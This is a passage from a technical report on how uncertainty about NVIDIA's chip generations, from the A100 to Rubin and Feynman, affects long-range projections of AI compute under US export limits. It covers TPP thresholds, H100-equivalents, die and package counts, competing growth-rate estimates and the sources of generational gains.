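# How uncertain NVIDIA chip progress affects long-range projections of compute under export limits

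## Compute caps, the units they use and NVIDIA's chip generations

A compute cap is a rule that limits how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) a country or buyer may obtain. Training and running large AI models takes specialised processors called AI chips or GPUs (graphics processing units), and the American company NVIDIA is the largest seller of them. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most powerful chips, especially to China. A cap may limit the performance of each chip, the number of chips, the total computing power a country builds up, or its share of some larger total.

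The effect of a compute cap in a future year depends on chips that do not exist yet, whether the cap limits the number of chips or their total compute. Suppose a government lets a country buy 100,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips each year. In 2023 the newest model was the H100. In late 2026 it is Rubin, which has almost nine times the H100's rating on the measure that US rules use, so the same quota allows almost nine times the compute. If the government fixes the total compute instead, nobody knows how many chips, dollars or megawatts it will take to reach that total. A projection to 2028 or 2030 therefore includes a guess about NVIDIA's future products, even if the guess is unstated.

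### Total Processing Performance

US rules rate a chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP). The definition sits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which took on its present, simpler structure with the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the entry with its formula:

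**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of these steps. The 2 reflects an industry convention that counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets usually follow this convention, so the speeds they list already include the 2, and doubling them again gives a TPP twice too high. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, which is 16 bits in the FP16 format, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes the calculations faster but less precise.

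The H100 performs about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP16, which a data sheet lists as about 989.5 trillion operations. Multiplying 989.5 by the format's 16-bit length gives a TPP of about 15,832. FP8 gives the same TPP because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. On later chips, TPP differs between formats, and the rule uses the highest value.

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest part of the entry if its TPP is at least 4,800, which corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8. It also falls there if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the first TPP threshold and 9.9 times the second, which is why *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank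 Institute for Progress (IFP), puts the H100 at almost ten times the thresholds while other accounts put it at about three. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China to fit the rules, has a TPP of about 2,368, just below another threshold of 2,400 in the entry.

TPP measures rated performance, the peak speed on the specification sheet. BIS uses the highest value the manufacturer claims, which real workloads rarely reach. The formula does not include memory. The H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) compared with the H100's 80, which makes it considerably better at running trained models.

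Specification sheets also mix dense and sparse peak speeds. A dense figure assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. A sparse figure assumes that it can skip some multiplications by zero, which on NVIDIA's chips requires at least two of every four consecutive values to be zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Sparsity doubles the H100's advertised FP16 speed to about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, say nobody uses it. BIS counts only dense figures. The H100's dense FP8 speed is also 1,979 trillion, so readers cannot tell from that number alone whether it is dense or sparse.

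### H100-equivalents

Forecasters mostly prefer to express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated performance, because readers can picture that unit. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Many projections start from Epoch AI's chip counts. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

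The choice of 8 bits matters little for the H100, but it changes the results for newer chips. By TPP, NVIDIA's B300 equals about 3.5 H100s, because its 4-bit speed sets its TPP. At 8 bits it runs only about a third as fast as at 4, and equals little more than two H100s. Rubin equals 8.8 H100s by TPP and at 8 bits, but only about four at 16 bits. Two forecasters who expect NVIDIA to ship the same chips can therefore differ by a factor of two in their compute estimates if they use different units.

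IFP faced this problem when it estimated how much more AI compute the United States would gain than China from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling. Counting NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at their 8-bit speed gave an American lead of 21 to 1, and counting them at their 4-bit speed gave 49 to 1. IFP leaned towards the lower number because, in December 2025, it had no evidence that leading companies were training large models at 4 bits in a way that benefited from the extra speed. That default is sensible for 2025 chips, but using it for 2030 means forecasting how people will build models as well as how hardware will improve.

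### NVIDIA's generations

NVIDIA's recent chip generations are Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, with Feynman still to come. Partway through some generations, NVIDIA releases a faster version, which it now calls "Ultra". The B300 is Blackwell Ultra, and it has a higher TPP than the B200 because NVIDIA specifically raised its 4-bit speed.

NVIDIA lists Rubin's 4-bit speed as 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion operations per second) for inference, which means running finished models, and 35 petaflops for training. When NVIDIA gave the chip's detailed specifications in March 2025, Patel and colleagues reported the 50 petaflops as dense. Footnotes on NVIDIA's specification sheet now mark the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* also lists the 50 "with sparsity". TPP uses the dense speed and takes the highest value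 across formats, so Rubin's TPP is 35,000 × 4 = 140,000. The dense 8-bit speed gives the same result (17,500 × 8), while the 16-bit speed gives only 64,000.

Treating Rubin's 50 petaflops as dense gives a TPP of 200,000, which is 43% too high. Halving it, the usual correction for a sparse figure, gives 100,000, which is 29% too low, because Rubin's sparse speed is only 1.43 times its dense speed. As an early cross-check, TechSpot put the 8-bit speed of a full 72-chip Rubin rack at 1.2 exaflops (1,200 petaflops), which implies a TPP of about 133,000 per chip, close to the number NVIDIA's current sheet supports. NVIDIA says Rubin can also compress some intermediate results into the sparse pattern while a model is running, so its sparse speed may prove more useful than the H100's did, but the export formula doesn't count sparse speed.

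In the table below, shipment dates up to the B300 come mainly from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which records when each chip first shipped. Large volumes could follow some months later. NVIDIA announced that Rubin's rack-scale system (a cabinet of chips wired together and sold as one machine) had shipped by 25 October 2026, the end of the quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Rubin's revenue in that first quarter at $20 billion.

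| Chip (generation) | Announced | First volume shipment | Dies per package | TPP, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | June 2020 | 1 | 4,992 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | Late 2022 | 1 | 15,832 |
| H200 (Hopper) | November 2023 | 2024 | 1 | 15,832 |
| H20 (Hopper, for China) | Late 2023 | February 2024 | 1 | 2,368 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | Late 2024 | 2 | 36,000 |
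| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | March 2025 | Mid-2025 | 2 | 56,000 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | Autumn 2026 | 2 | 140,000 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 | 4 in the March 2025 plan | 280,000 in the March 2025 plan |
| Feynman | Named March 2025 | Planned for 2028 | Not published | Not published |

The Blackwell rows refer to chips sold separately. Most buyers bought Blackwell chips in rack-scale systems, labelled GB200 and GB300, where each chip is rated about 10% higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts Rubin's 35 petaflops at 3.5 times the performance of a GB200 chip, which gives the GB200 chip a TPP of 40,000.

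The last two rows rest on much weaker evidence than the others. Rubin Ultra's TPP comes from the 8-bit speed that NVIDIA gave in 2025 for a rack of 144 such chips, and the company has since changed the systems it plans to build around them. There is hardly anything to enter for Feynman, although a projection to 2030 has to include a number for it. Engadget's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 live* (2025) recorded little more than the name, and a year later SemiAnalysis (2026) had only early hints of the architecture.

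### Dies and packages

The table counts packages, which are finished chips that may each hold several dies, or single pieces of silicon. The distinction hardly mattered through the Hopper generation, since NVIDIA's main AI chips had one die each. As dies approached the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print, NVIDIA joined two of them in each Blackwell package. NVIDIA has called both the die and the package a "GPU".

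At NVIDIA's conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang compared Hopper and Blackwell sales to the four largest American cloud companies. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports 1.3 million Hopper chips in 2024 and 1.8 million Blackwell packages, or 3.6 million dies, by that point in 2025. Blackwell's lead is therefore 1.4 to 1 counting packages, or 2.8 to 1 counting dies. At the same event, NVIDIA named the coming Rubin rack NVL144 for its 144 dies, although it held 72 packages, like the Blackwell rack. The company later went back to the name NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Roadmaps and forecasts from 2025 still use the old name.

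A projection that multiplies a count of dies by the performance of a package gives twice the correct compute, and the opposite mistake gives half. A quota of "100,000 Rubin GPUs" is about 884,000 H100-equivalents if "GPU" means a package and about 442,000 if it means a die. The export formula avoids this problem because BIS adds up the TPP of all processing units on the integrated circuit.

Even when packages are counted correctly, they can differ in performance. The B30A, a chip NVIDIA proposed for China, would have offered half the B300's performance at half its price, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). A buyer with a fixed budget could order twice as many B30As and lose little, unless the rule also limited the number of chips.

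### From chips to a total

All projections of this kind rest on one identity. The compute available equals the number of chips times the performance per chip, summed over generations:

**C = N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + N₃P₃ + …**

Each N is the number of chips of one generation, and each P is the performance of one such chip. C is a country's installed stock of compute if the N's count every chip in use there, or the compute added in a year if they count only that year's purchases. Export licensing uses the same multiplication. The regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants to state the total aggregated TPP of each item, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally limits a licence to the quantity on the purchase order. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, BIS's short-lived attempt to control the worldwide spread of large chip clusters, also set totals for whole countries.

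When the identity is applied to Huang's later sales figures, the total depends on whether dies or packages are counted. He said that by October 2025 NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI points out that the second number counts dies, so there were 3 million Blackwell packages. At 8-bit precision, each Blackwell package in a rack-scale system equals about 2.5 H100s, so the Blackwell chips add 7.6 million H100-equivalents to Hopper's 4 million, for a total of 11.6 million. Treating the 6 million as packages gives 19.2 million, which is 65% too high and well above the just over 15 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives for all the major makers together. Epoch AI's model, which works back from revenue and prices, produced 2.54 million Blackwell packages instead of 3 million, so N is uncertain by about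 15% even for chips already sold.

Dividing a projection's total performance by its number of chips gives the speed it assumes for each chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates past growth to a leading machine in 2030 with two million chips that together perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. That is 10¹⁶ operations per second per chip, about ten times the speed of an H100. Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits, so NVIDIA or a rival would have to make a chip 2.5 times as fast within four years. If chips stayed at Rubin's 16-bit speed, two million of them would deliver 40% of the projected total.

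### Two meanings of effective compute

Some projections report "effective compute" instead of rated compute, and the phrase has two meanings. The first is a hardware measure that adjusts rated compute for the useful work chips do, given their memory, connections and the number formats that suit the task. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a measure of this kind, an index of how well chips run AI agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

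The second meaning of effective compute also counts better algorithms. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute in this sense doubles without any new chips. A forecast of "ten times the effective compute by 2030" could therefore mean ten times the hardware capacity, or two and a half times the hardware capacity with algorithms that are four times as efficient. An export limit directly restricts only hardware, so a country under a strict cap can still show fast growth on the second measure. This report uses the hardware meaning below unless it says otherwise.

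## How fast NVIDIA chips have improved, and why estimates differ

Forecasters usually extend the identity C = N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + … to 2030 by measuring how fast past chips improved and assuming that the rate continues. Published rates range from 23% to 138% a year. Over five years, a chip line would become 2.8 times as fast at the lowest rate and 76 times as fast at the highest.

Researchers who estimate these rates largely agree on how fast any given chip is. They disagree about which chips to count and whether switching to numbers stored in fewer bits is progress. They also treat tensor cores differently. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA added them to its chips in 2017, alongside the ordinary cores that process numbers individually.

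### Eighteen years of data-centre chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to each specification:

**Y = αe^(βt)**

Y is a chip's performance, t is its release year, and α and β are constants. In logarithms the curve is a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, so linear regression can estimate the slope β. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For dense 16-bit performance, β is about 0.484, so performance grows 62.3% a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

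Every model has equal weight in that regression, so small cards such as the A2 and L4 count as much as the A100 and H100. A second regression, on 18 chips that were roughly the best of each year, gave 68.7% a year. The paper plots 90% confidence intervals but doesn't give the numbers. Its sample sizes and measures of fit imply intervals of about 58% to 66% for all the chips and 63% to 74% for the yearly best.

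The 16-bit series contains two jumps that later chips cannot repeat. NVIDIA's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and ran 16-bit work at their 32-bit speed, so the series uses 32-bit speeds for those years. The first jump came in 2016 with the P100, which ran 16-bit work twice as fast as 32-bit work. The second came in 2017, when the V100 added tensor cores. In Epoch AI's table of chip specifications, the P100 performs about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the V100 about 120 trillion with its tensor cores. Without them, the V100 performs only 31 trillion. The regression treats both jumps as part of steady growth over 18 years. It also treats a package with two dies as one GPU, so the second die in each Blackwell package counts as an improvement.

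Memory improved much more slowly. Across all 102 chips, memory size grew by 23.4% a year and memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) by 22.6%. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can perform for each byte it fetches therefore rose by 32.5% a year, or about fourfold every five years. A forecaster who applies the 62.3% rate to work that depends on memory will overstate the gain. Power consumption rose by only 4.6% a year across the whole range, but by 8.6% for the yearly best, which went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

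### The lower estimates

Before this study, forecasters mostly relied on an estimate that computational performance doubles every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found this rate in a sample of 47 accelerators (chips for AI and similar work). *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found the same rate in Epoch AI's larger database and reported it as 36% growth a year.

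Part of the gap between 36% and 62.3% comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's database includes any GPU or similar processor that developers used to train a notable AI model or that large cloud companies rent out for AI work, along with other chips clearly built for AI. It therefore mixes NVIDIA's data-centre chips with its gaming cards and with chips from Google, AMD, Huawei and others. Meta's first in-house AI chip, for example, appeared in 2023 with about a twentieth of the H100's 16-bit speed. It lowers the trend because a regression that weights every chip equally counts it as much as the H100.

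The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch AI kept ordinary 16-bit speed and tensor-core speed in separate series, so the jump from one to the other raised neither growth rate. Its 2023 report estimated that jump separately, at roughly ten times the ordinary 32-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues' series switches from 32-bit speed on ordinary cores to 16-bit speed on tensor cores, so it includes the jump. A tenfold gain spread evenly over 18 years equals 13.6% a year, enough on its own to raise annual growth from 36% to about 55%. This calculation is rough because a regression does not spread a jump evenly. Epoch AI's separation is also imperfect, since its table lists the B200 at the same speed in both series.

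Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because both kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip. When NVIDIA cut back the B300's 64-bit circuits, for instance, it freed room for tensor cores. That is a good reason to pool them when measuring past progress, but extending the pooled 62.3% rate into the future assumes that something as large as the arrival of tensor cores will happen again. Between the V100 and Rubin, the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chip rose from about 120 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second in nine years, or 48% a year. This is about midway between the two published rates.

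The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give a still lower estimate in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, with computing speed growing 23% a year and prices falling 1% a year. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this estimate uses only 32-bit speeds on ordinary cores, taken from a public database that covers laptop, desktop and workstation GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD as well as data-centre models. The comparable growth rate in Del Sozzo and colleagues' own data is 51.4%, which measures 32-bit performance with tensor cores included. The 23% figure may suit a study of productivity across the economy, but it describes few of the chips that export rules cover.

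### Huang's law

The highest estimate is called Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a thousandfold gain in a single GPU's performance on AI inference over a decade, or a doubling every year. In 2024 Huang presented a faster version, with a thousandfold gain in eight years. He compared the P100's 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 with Blackwell's 20,000 trillion in 2024, which is growth of 138% a year.

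That comparison sets the P100's speed on dense 16-bit operations against Blackwell's speed on sparse 4-bit operations. NVIDIA rates its 72-chip GB200 rack, with sparsity, at 360 petaflops at 16 bits, 720 at 8 bits and 1,440 at 4 bits. Removing the sparsity halves the Blackwell figure to 10,000 trillion, and going from 4 bits back to 16 divides it by four, to 2,500 trillion. The two chips then differ by a factor of about 130, or growth of 84% a year. This is still above the long-run trend, largely because the comparison starts with the P100, NVIDIA's last flagship data-centre chip without tensor cores.

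Shorter numbers benefit developers whose models tolerate them, so the law fairly describes the fastest arithmetic each chip offered. But it is a poor basis for extrapolation, because NVIDIA has already gone from 16 bits to 4, and only two more halvings remain before a number has a single bit. The law also gives the wrong rate of improvement for US export rules, because halving the bit length to double the speed leaves TPP unchanged.

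The table below compares the rates. The last column is (1 + g)⁵, where g is the yearly growth rate.

| Estimate | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | GPUs of all classes, 32-bit, ordinary cores only | 23% | 3.3 years | 2.8 times |
| Rahman | AI chips of many makers, 16-bit, tensor cores separate | 36% | 2.3 years | 4.7 times |
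| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all chips | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, cores pooled | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 11.3 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, yearly best | 18 top NVIDIA GPUs, 16-bit, cores pooled | 68.7% | 1.33 years | 13.7 times |
| Huang's law, 2024 version | NVIDIA's flagship chips, 16-bit dense to 4-bit sparse | 138% | 0.8 years | 76 times |

Suppose a rule lets a country buy 100,000 top NVIDIA chips in 2030. The B300 of 2025 equals about 2.3 H100s at 16-bit precision. If performance grew 36% a year from that base, the quota would equal 1.1 million H100s. It would equal 2.6 million at 62.3% a year and 17 million under Huang's law.

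### Growth per dollar

Chips have become more expensive as well as faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose by 14.8% a year across NVIDIA's data-centre range, doubling about every five years, and by 22.7% a year for each year's best chips. 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year. They had to leave out about a third of the chips because they had no price for them. NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for its top models, and large buyers negotiate their own.

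The older studies agree more closely on growth per dollar than on growth per chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's earlier ones. At 32 bits, they find growth of 51% a year per chip, against Epoch AI's 28%, but the per-dollar figures are nearly the same, at 31% and 30%. At 16 bits, the gap narrows from 62% against 36% per chip to 41% against 30% per dollar.

Epoch AI has since published an estimate with a different design, covering 24 chips from several makers and weighting each by what buyers spent on it. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total TPP of all chips sold by total spending in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 49%.

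Growth was uneven around that average. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were still mostly buying Hopper chips, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. Over five years, the slow rate would multiply performance per dollar by 1.3 and the fast rate by 32. The average also depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 between Epoch AI's first and last quarters, which is about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because a regression gives extra weight to a rise in the middle of a series.

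The data contain essentially one change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, and end before Rubin shipped. The interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling those 12 quarters, so it cannot reflect how often new generations will arrive or how large the next improvement will be. The price data are also weak. Epoch AI used one representative price for most chips throughout the period, and it valued Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies paid their manufacturing partners, which understates what an outside buyer would pay.

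Estimates of chip progress depend on whether performance is measured per chip or per dollar. In Epoch AI's comparison, the GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Over those nine years, performance grew about 80% a year per chip but only 49% per dollar. The per-chip rate determines how much compute a quota on the number of chips allows, while the per-dollar rate determines how much a buyer limited by budget can afford.

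Both limits can apply to the same buyer. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the whole range, a quota of 100,000 chips a year would allow 11.3 times as much compute after five years, but filling it would cost twice as much. A buyer with a fixed budget could fill only half the quota and would get about 5.5 times as much compute. A projection that multiplies future spending by performance per dollar already includes chip improvements, so applying a growth rate per chip as well would count the same progress twice.

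### The trend and the next chip

The interval of 63% to 74% for each year's best chips is a confidence interval for the average growth rate between 2007 and 2025. Forecasters usually want to know about a particular future chip, which requires a prediction interval. That interval is wider because individual chips fall above or below the trend line.

Standard regression theory gives the variance of each in logarithms:

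**Trend line in year t: s² × (1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)**

**A single chip in year t: s² × (1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)**

Here n is the number of chips, t̄ is their average release year, S is the sum of the squared distances of the release years from that average, and s is the typical distance of a chip from the line. More data makes 1/n and the last term smaller, so researchers can estimate the line more precisely. The extra 1 in the second formula represents a single chip's scatter around the line, which more data doesn't remove.

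The published fit for the 18 yearly best chips implies an s of about 0.43 if their release dates are spread evenly over the period, so a typical chip lies above or below the trend line by a factor of about 1.5. For 2026, the 90% interval extends a factor of about 1.45 either way for the trend line and 2.3 for a single chip. By 2030, these factors grow to about 1.6 and 2.5. If the trend line predicted 25,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for 2030, the interval would be about 15,000 to 40,000 trillion for the line and about 10,000 to 61,000 trillion for that year's best chip.

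Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. The formulas assume that each chip's deviation from the trend line is independent of the previous chip's, but NVIDIA sells the same design for years. The B200 and B300, released a year apart, have the same dense 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second. If a generation falls short of the trend, its later update may well fall short too. A projection that starts from one recent chip, as many do, also carries that chip's deviation into every later year.

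Both intervals also assume that the exponential curve will continue to hold, which is a separate and larger uncertainty.

### Constant or slowing growth

Del Sozzo and colleagues do not expect the growth rates they estimate to last. They attribute much of the recent gain to measures that may soon yield less, such as shorter number formats and packages with more dies. Progress has also slowed before in desktop processors. In the late 1990s, Intel's were improving only slightly faster than NVIDIA's best chips have improved in 16-bit speed. However, a constant growth rate accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the best chips' speed over 18 years. This close fit is weaker evidence of continued growth at that rate than it seems, because a slowdown that has only just begun is hard to distinguish from a constant rate.

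Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, built a slowdown into their projection. They wanted to know when data-centre GPUs could run the software of self-driving cars remotely, so they needed chip speeds up to 2040. In their model the yearly growth rate r itself declines:

**r(t) = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞)e^(−λ(t − 2025))**

The rate of improvement starts at 64% a year (r₀) and falls toward 10% (r∞). With λ at 0.15, the gap between the current rate and r∞ halves about every 4.6 years. A chip in 2030 would then be about 7 times as fast as one in 2025, compared with nearly 12 times if the rate stayed at 64%. The long-run rate and the speed of the decline are assumptions, since four chips released between 2020 and 2025 cannot establish them.

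The starting growth rate is too high. Parsa and colleagues calculated it from 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the A100 in 2020 and 3,750 trillion for the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 at 2,250 trillion, and Epoch AI lists it at 2,500 trillion. The 3,750 trillion figure is close to a quarter of the B300's 4-bit speed, so it may come from the usual rule that speed halves when the bit length doubles, which doesn't hold for the B300 because its 4-bit speed is boosted. If the B300's 16-bit speed is 2,250 trillion, growth from 2020 to 2025 was about 48% a year, and the same slowdown model projects about a fivefold gain by 2030.

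The error affects the starting point as well as the growth rate. The published slowdown model multiplies 3,750 trillion operations per second by seven, which gives about 26,000 trillion in 2030. The corrected calculation multiplies 2,250 trillion by five, which gives about 11,000 trillion. Constant growth of 62.3% a year from the correct starting point gives about 25,000 trillion. The published model nearly matches this because its inflated starting point cancels the slowdown.

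Rubin provides an early test of the models. The model as published implies roughly 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for 2026, but Rubin performs 4,000 trillion. With the corrected inputs, the model gives about 3,300 trillion, and Rubin is about a fifth faster than that. Constant growth of 62.3% a year from the B300 gives 3,650 trillion, which is closer. But the same rate applied from the B200 in 2024 gives 5,900 trillion, far above Rubin, because 16-bit speed did not rise between the B200 and the B300. Rubin alone cannot show which model is better, because the constant-growth estimate depends so heavily on the base year.

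Comparing flagship chips at two-year intervals avoids some of this problem. The growth rates below are calculated from the chips' 16-bit speeds and TPP values.

| Step | 16-bit speed, growth per year | TPP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) to H100 (2022) | 78% | 78% |
| H100 (2022) to B200 (2024) | 51% | 51% |
| B200 (2024) to Rubin (2026) | 33% | 97% |

Growth in 16-bit speed has slowed with each step. TPP growth has not slowed, because NVIDIA raised Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit training speeds by much more than its 16-bit speed. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew by about 42% a year and TPP by about 72%. If both rates continued for another four years after Rubin, the top chip of 2030 would equal about 16 H100s at 16 bits and about 78 by TPP.

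## What produces the gain from one generation to the next

Whether TPP can keep growing at 72% a year after Rubin depends on how NVIDIA reached that rate. A chip's TPP is the product of four factors:

**TPP = T × D × f × k**

T is the number of transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits, on each die. D is the number of dies in the package, and f is the clock speed, or the number of steps the circuits take each second. The last factor, k, is the work per transistor in each step, measured like TPP as operations times bit length. Dividing TPP by the other three factors gives k, so k reflects both the design of the circuits and the number formats they support.

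### From the A100 to Rubin

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to lecture slides from Imperial College London, and the A100 has 54.2 billion. NVIDIA also raised the clock speed for matrix work from 1.41 to 1.83 gigahertz (billions of steps per second). The extra transistors and faster clock alone would have made the H100 1.48 × 1.30 = 1.92 times as fast as the A100. Its TPP is 3.17 times the A100's, so each transistor does about 1.66 times as much work per step.

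Blackwell's gain came mainly from its second die. NVIDIA reports 208 billion transistors for the whole package, or 104 billion per die, 1.3 times the H100's count. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) put the clock speed of the GB200, the version used in rack-scale systems, at 1.90 gigahertz. The increases in die count, transistors per die and clock speed multiply to 2.70, but the GB200's TPP of 40,000 is only 2.53 times the H100's, so k fell by about 6%.

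Rubin also has two dies, but it has 336 billion transistors and a clock speed of 2.38 gigahertz. The increases in transistor count and clock speed together account for a factor of 2.02. TPP rose by a factor of 3.5, so k, the work per transistor per clock cycle, rose by a factor of 1.73. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, so k fell by about a fifth.

| Step | Transistors per die | Dies | Clock speed | Work per transistor per step (k) | Total gain |
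|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.48 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| H100 to GB200 | 1.30 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 2.53 |
| GB200 to Rubin, by TPP | 1.62 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 3.50 |
| GB200 to Rubin, 16-bit only | 1.62 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| A100 to Rubin, by TPP | 3.10 | 2 | 1.69 | 2.68 | 28.0 |

A 28-fold gain in six years is growth of 74% a year. With one die per package, growth would have been 55% a year, and without the faster clock either, 42%. The increase in transistors per die alone would have produced growth of 21% a year. That figure may be slightly high, because NVIDIA's transistor count for Rubin covers the full chip and may include the small extra dies that handle its connections.

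Chu and colleagues break down Rubin's gain differently. NVIDIA builds its chips from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own tensor cores. Rubin has 224 SMs, 1.4 times the GB200's 160. Each Rubin SM does twice as much 4-bit or 8-bit matrix work per step, and the clock is 25% faster, so the total gain is 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5. NVIDIA did not double the 16-bit work per step, so the same calculation gives 1.75 at 16 bits. The listed gain is 1.6, perhaps because the chip runs 16-bit work at a lower clock speed.

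Most of Blackwell's gain comes from the second die if we count transistors, but from wider tensor cores if we count SMs, because the number of SMs rose only from 132 to 160 while each did twice as much work per step. These are two descriptions of the same gain, since NVIDIA used the second die's transistors to build larger SMs. A forecaster who multiplies a doubling for the extra die by a doubling for the wider tensor cores therefore counts the gain twice.

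### Die area and packaging

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern onto silicon through a mask called a reticle, and one exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The A100 die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100 die measures 814. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800 square millimetres. NVIDIA has had almost no room to enlarge a single die since 2020, so it can add silicon only by adding dies.

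NVIDIA sold products with several GPU dies before Blackwell, such as the K80, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a relatively slow switch on the circuit board connected the dies. In Blackwell and Rubin, a fast direct link lets two dies work as one GPU.

In Rubin, NVIDIA also moved the circuits for outside connections from the main dies to small, separate dies. In 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that this could free 20–30% of the main dies' area for computing. NVIDIA can make this move only once, since those circuits are no longer on the main dies.

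Larger packages are harder to build. The dies sit on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, and the interposer sits on a larger base called a substrate. These parts expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package. Blackwell's packages have a metal lid that spreads heat and resists warping, while Rubin's have a two-part lid and an additional stiffener.

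NVIDIA's since-cancelled 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra put four full-size dies in a row. A single interposer for that package would have covered nearly eight times the area that can be printed in one exposure, so Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to split the interposer in two. They also expected the substrate to exceed the industry's standard maximum of 120 millimetres in width and height.

The number of dies strongly affects a forecast because it can rise only in large jumps. Going from two dies to four over two years would raise performance per chip by 41% a year even if nothing else improved. If a forecaster includes that jump and the four-die package fails, the estimate of performance per chip will be double the actual figure.

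### Transistor density

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's main AI chips, makes Rubin with its 3-nanometre process. According to Patel and colleagues, this process fits many more logic circuits into the same area than Blackwell's does, but it hardly shrinks SRAM, the fast memory on the die that holds data close to the circuits that use it. As logic shrinks faster than memory, memory takes up a larger share of the die, and each new process brings a smaller gain.

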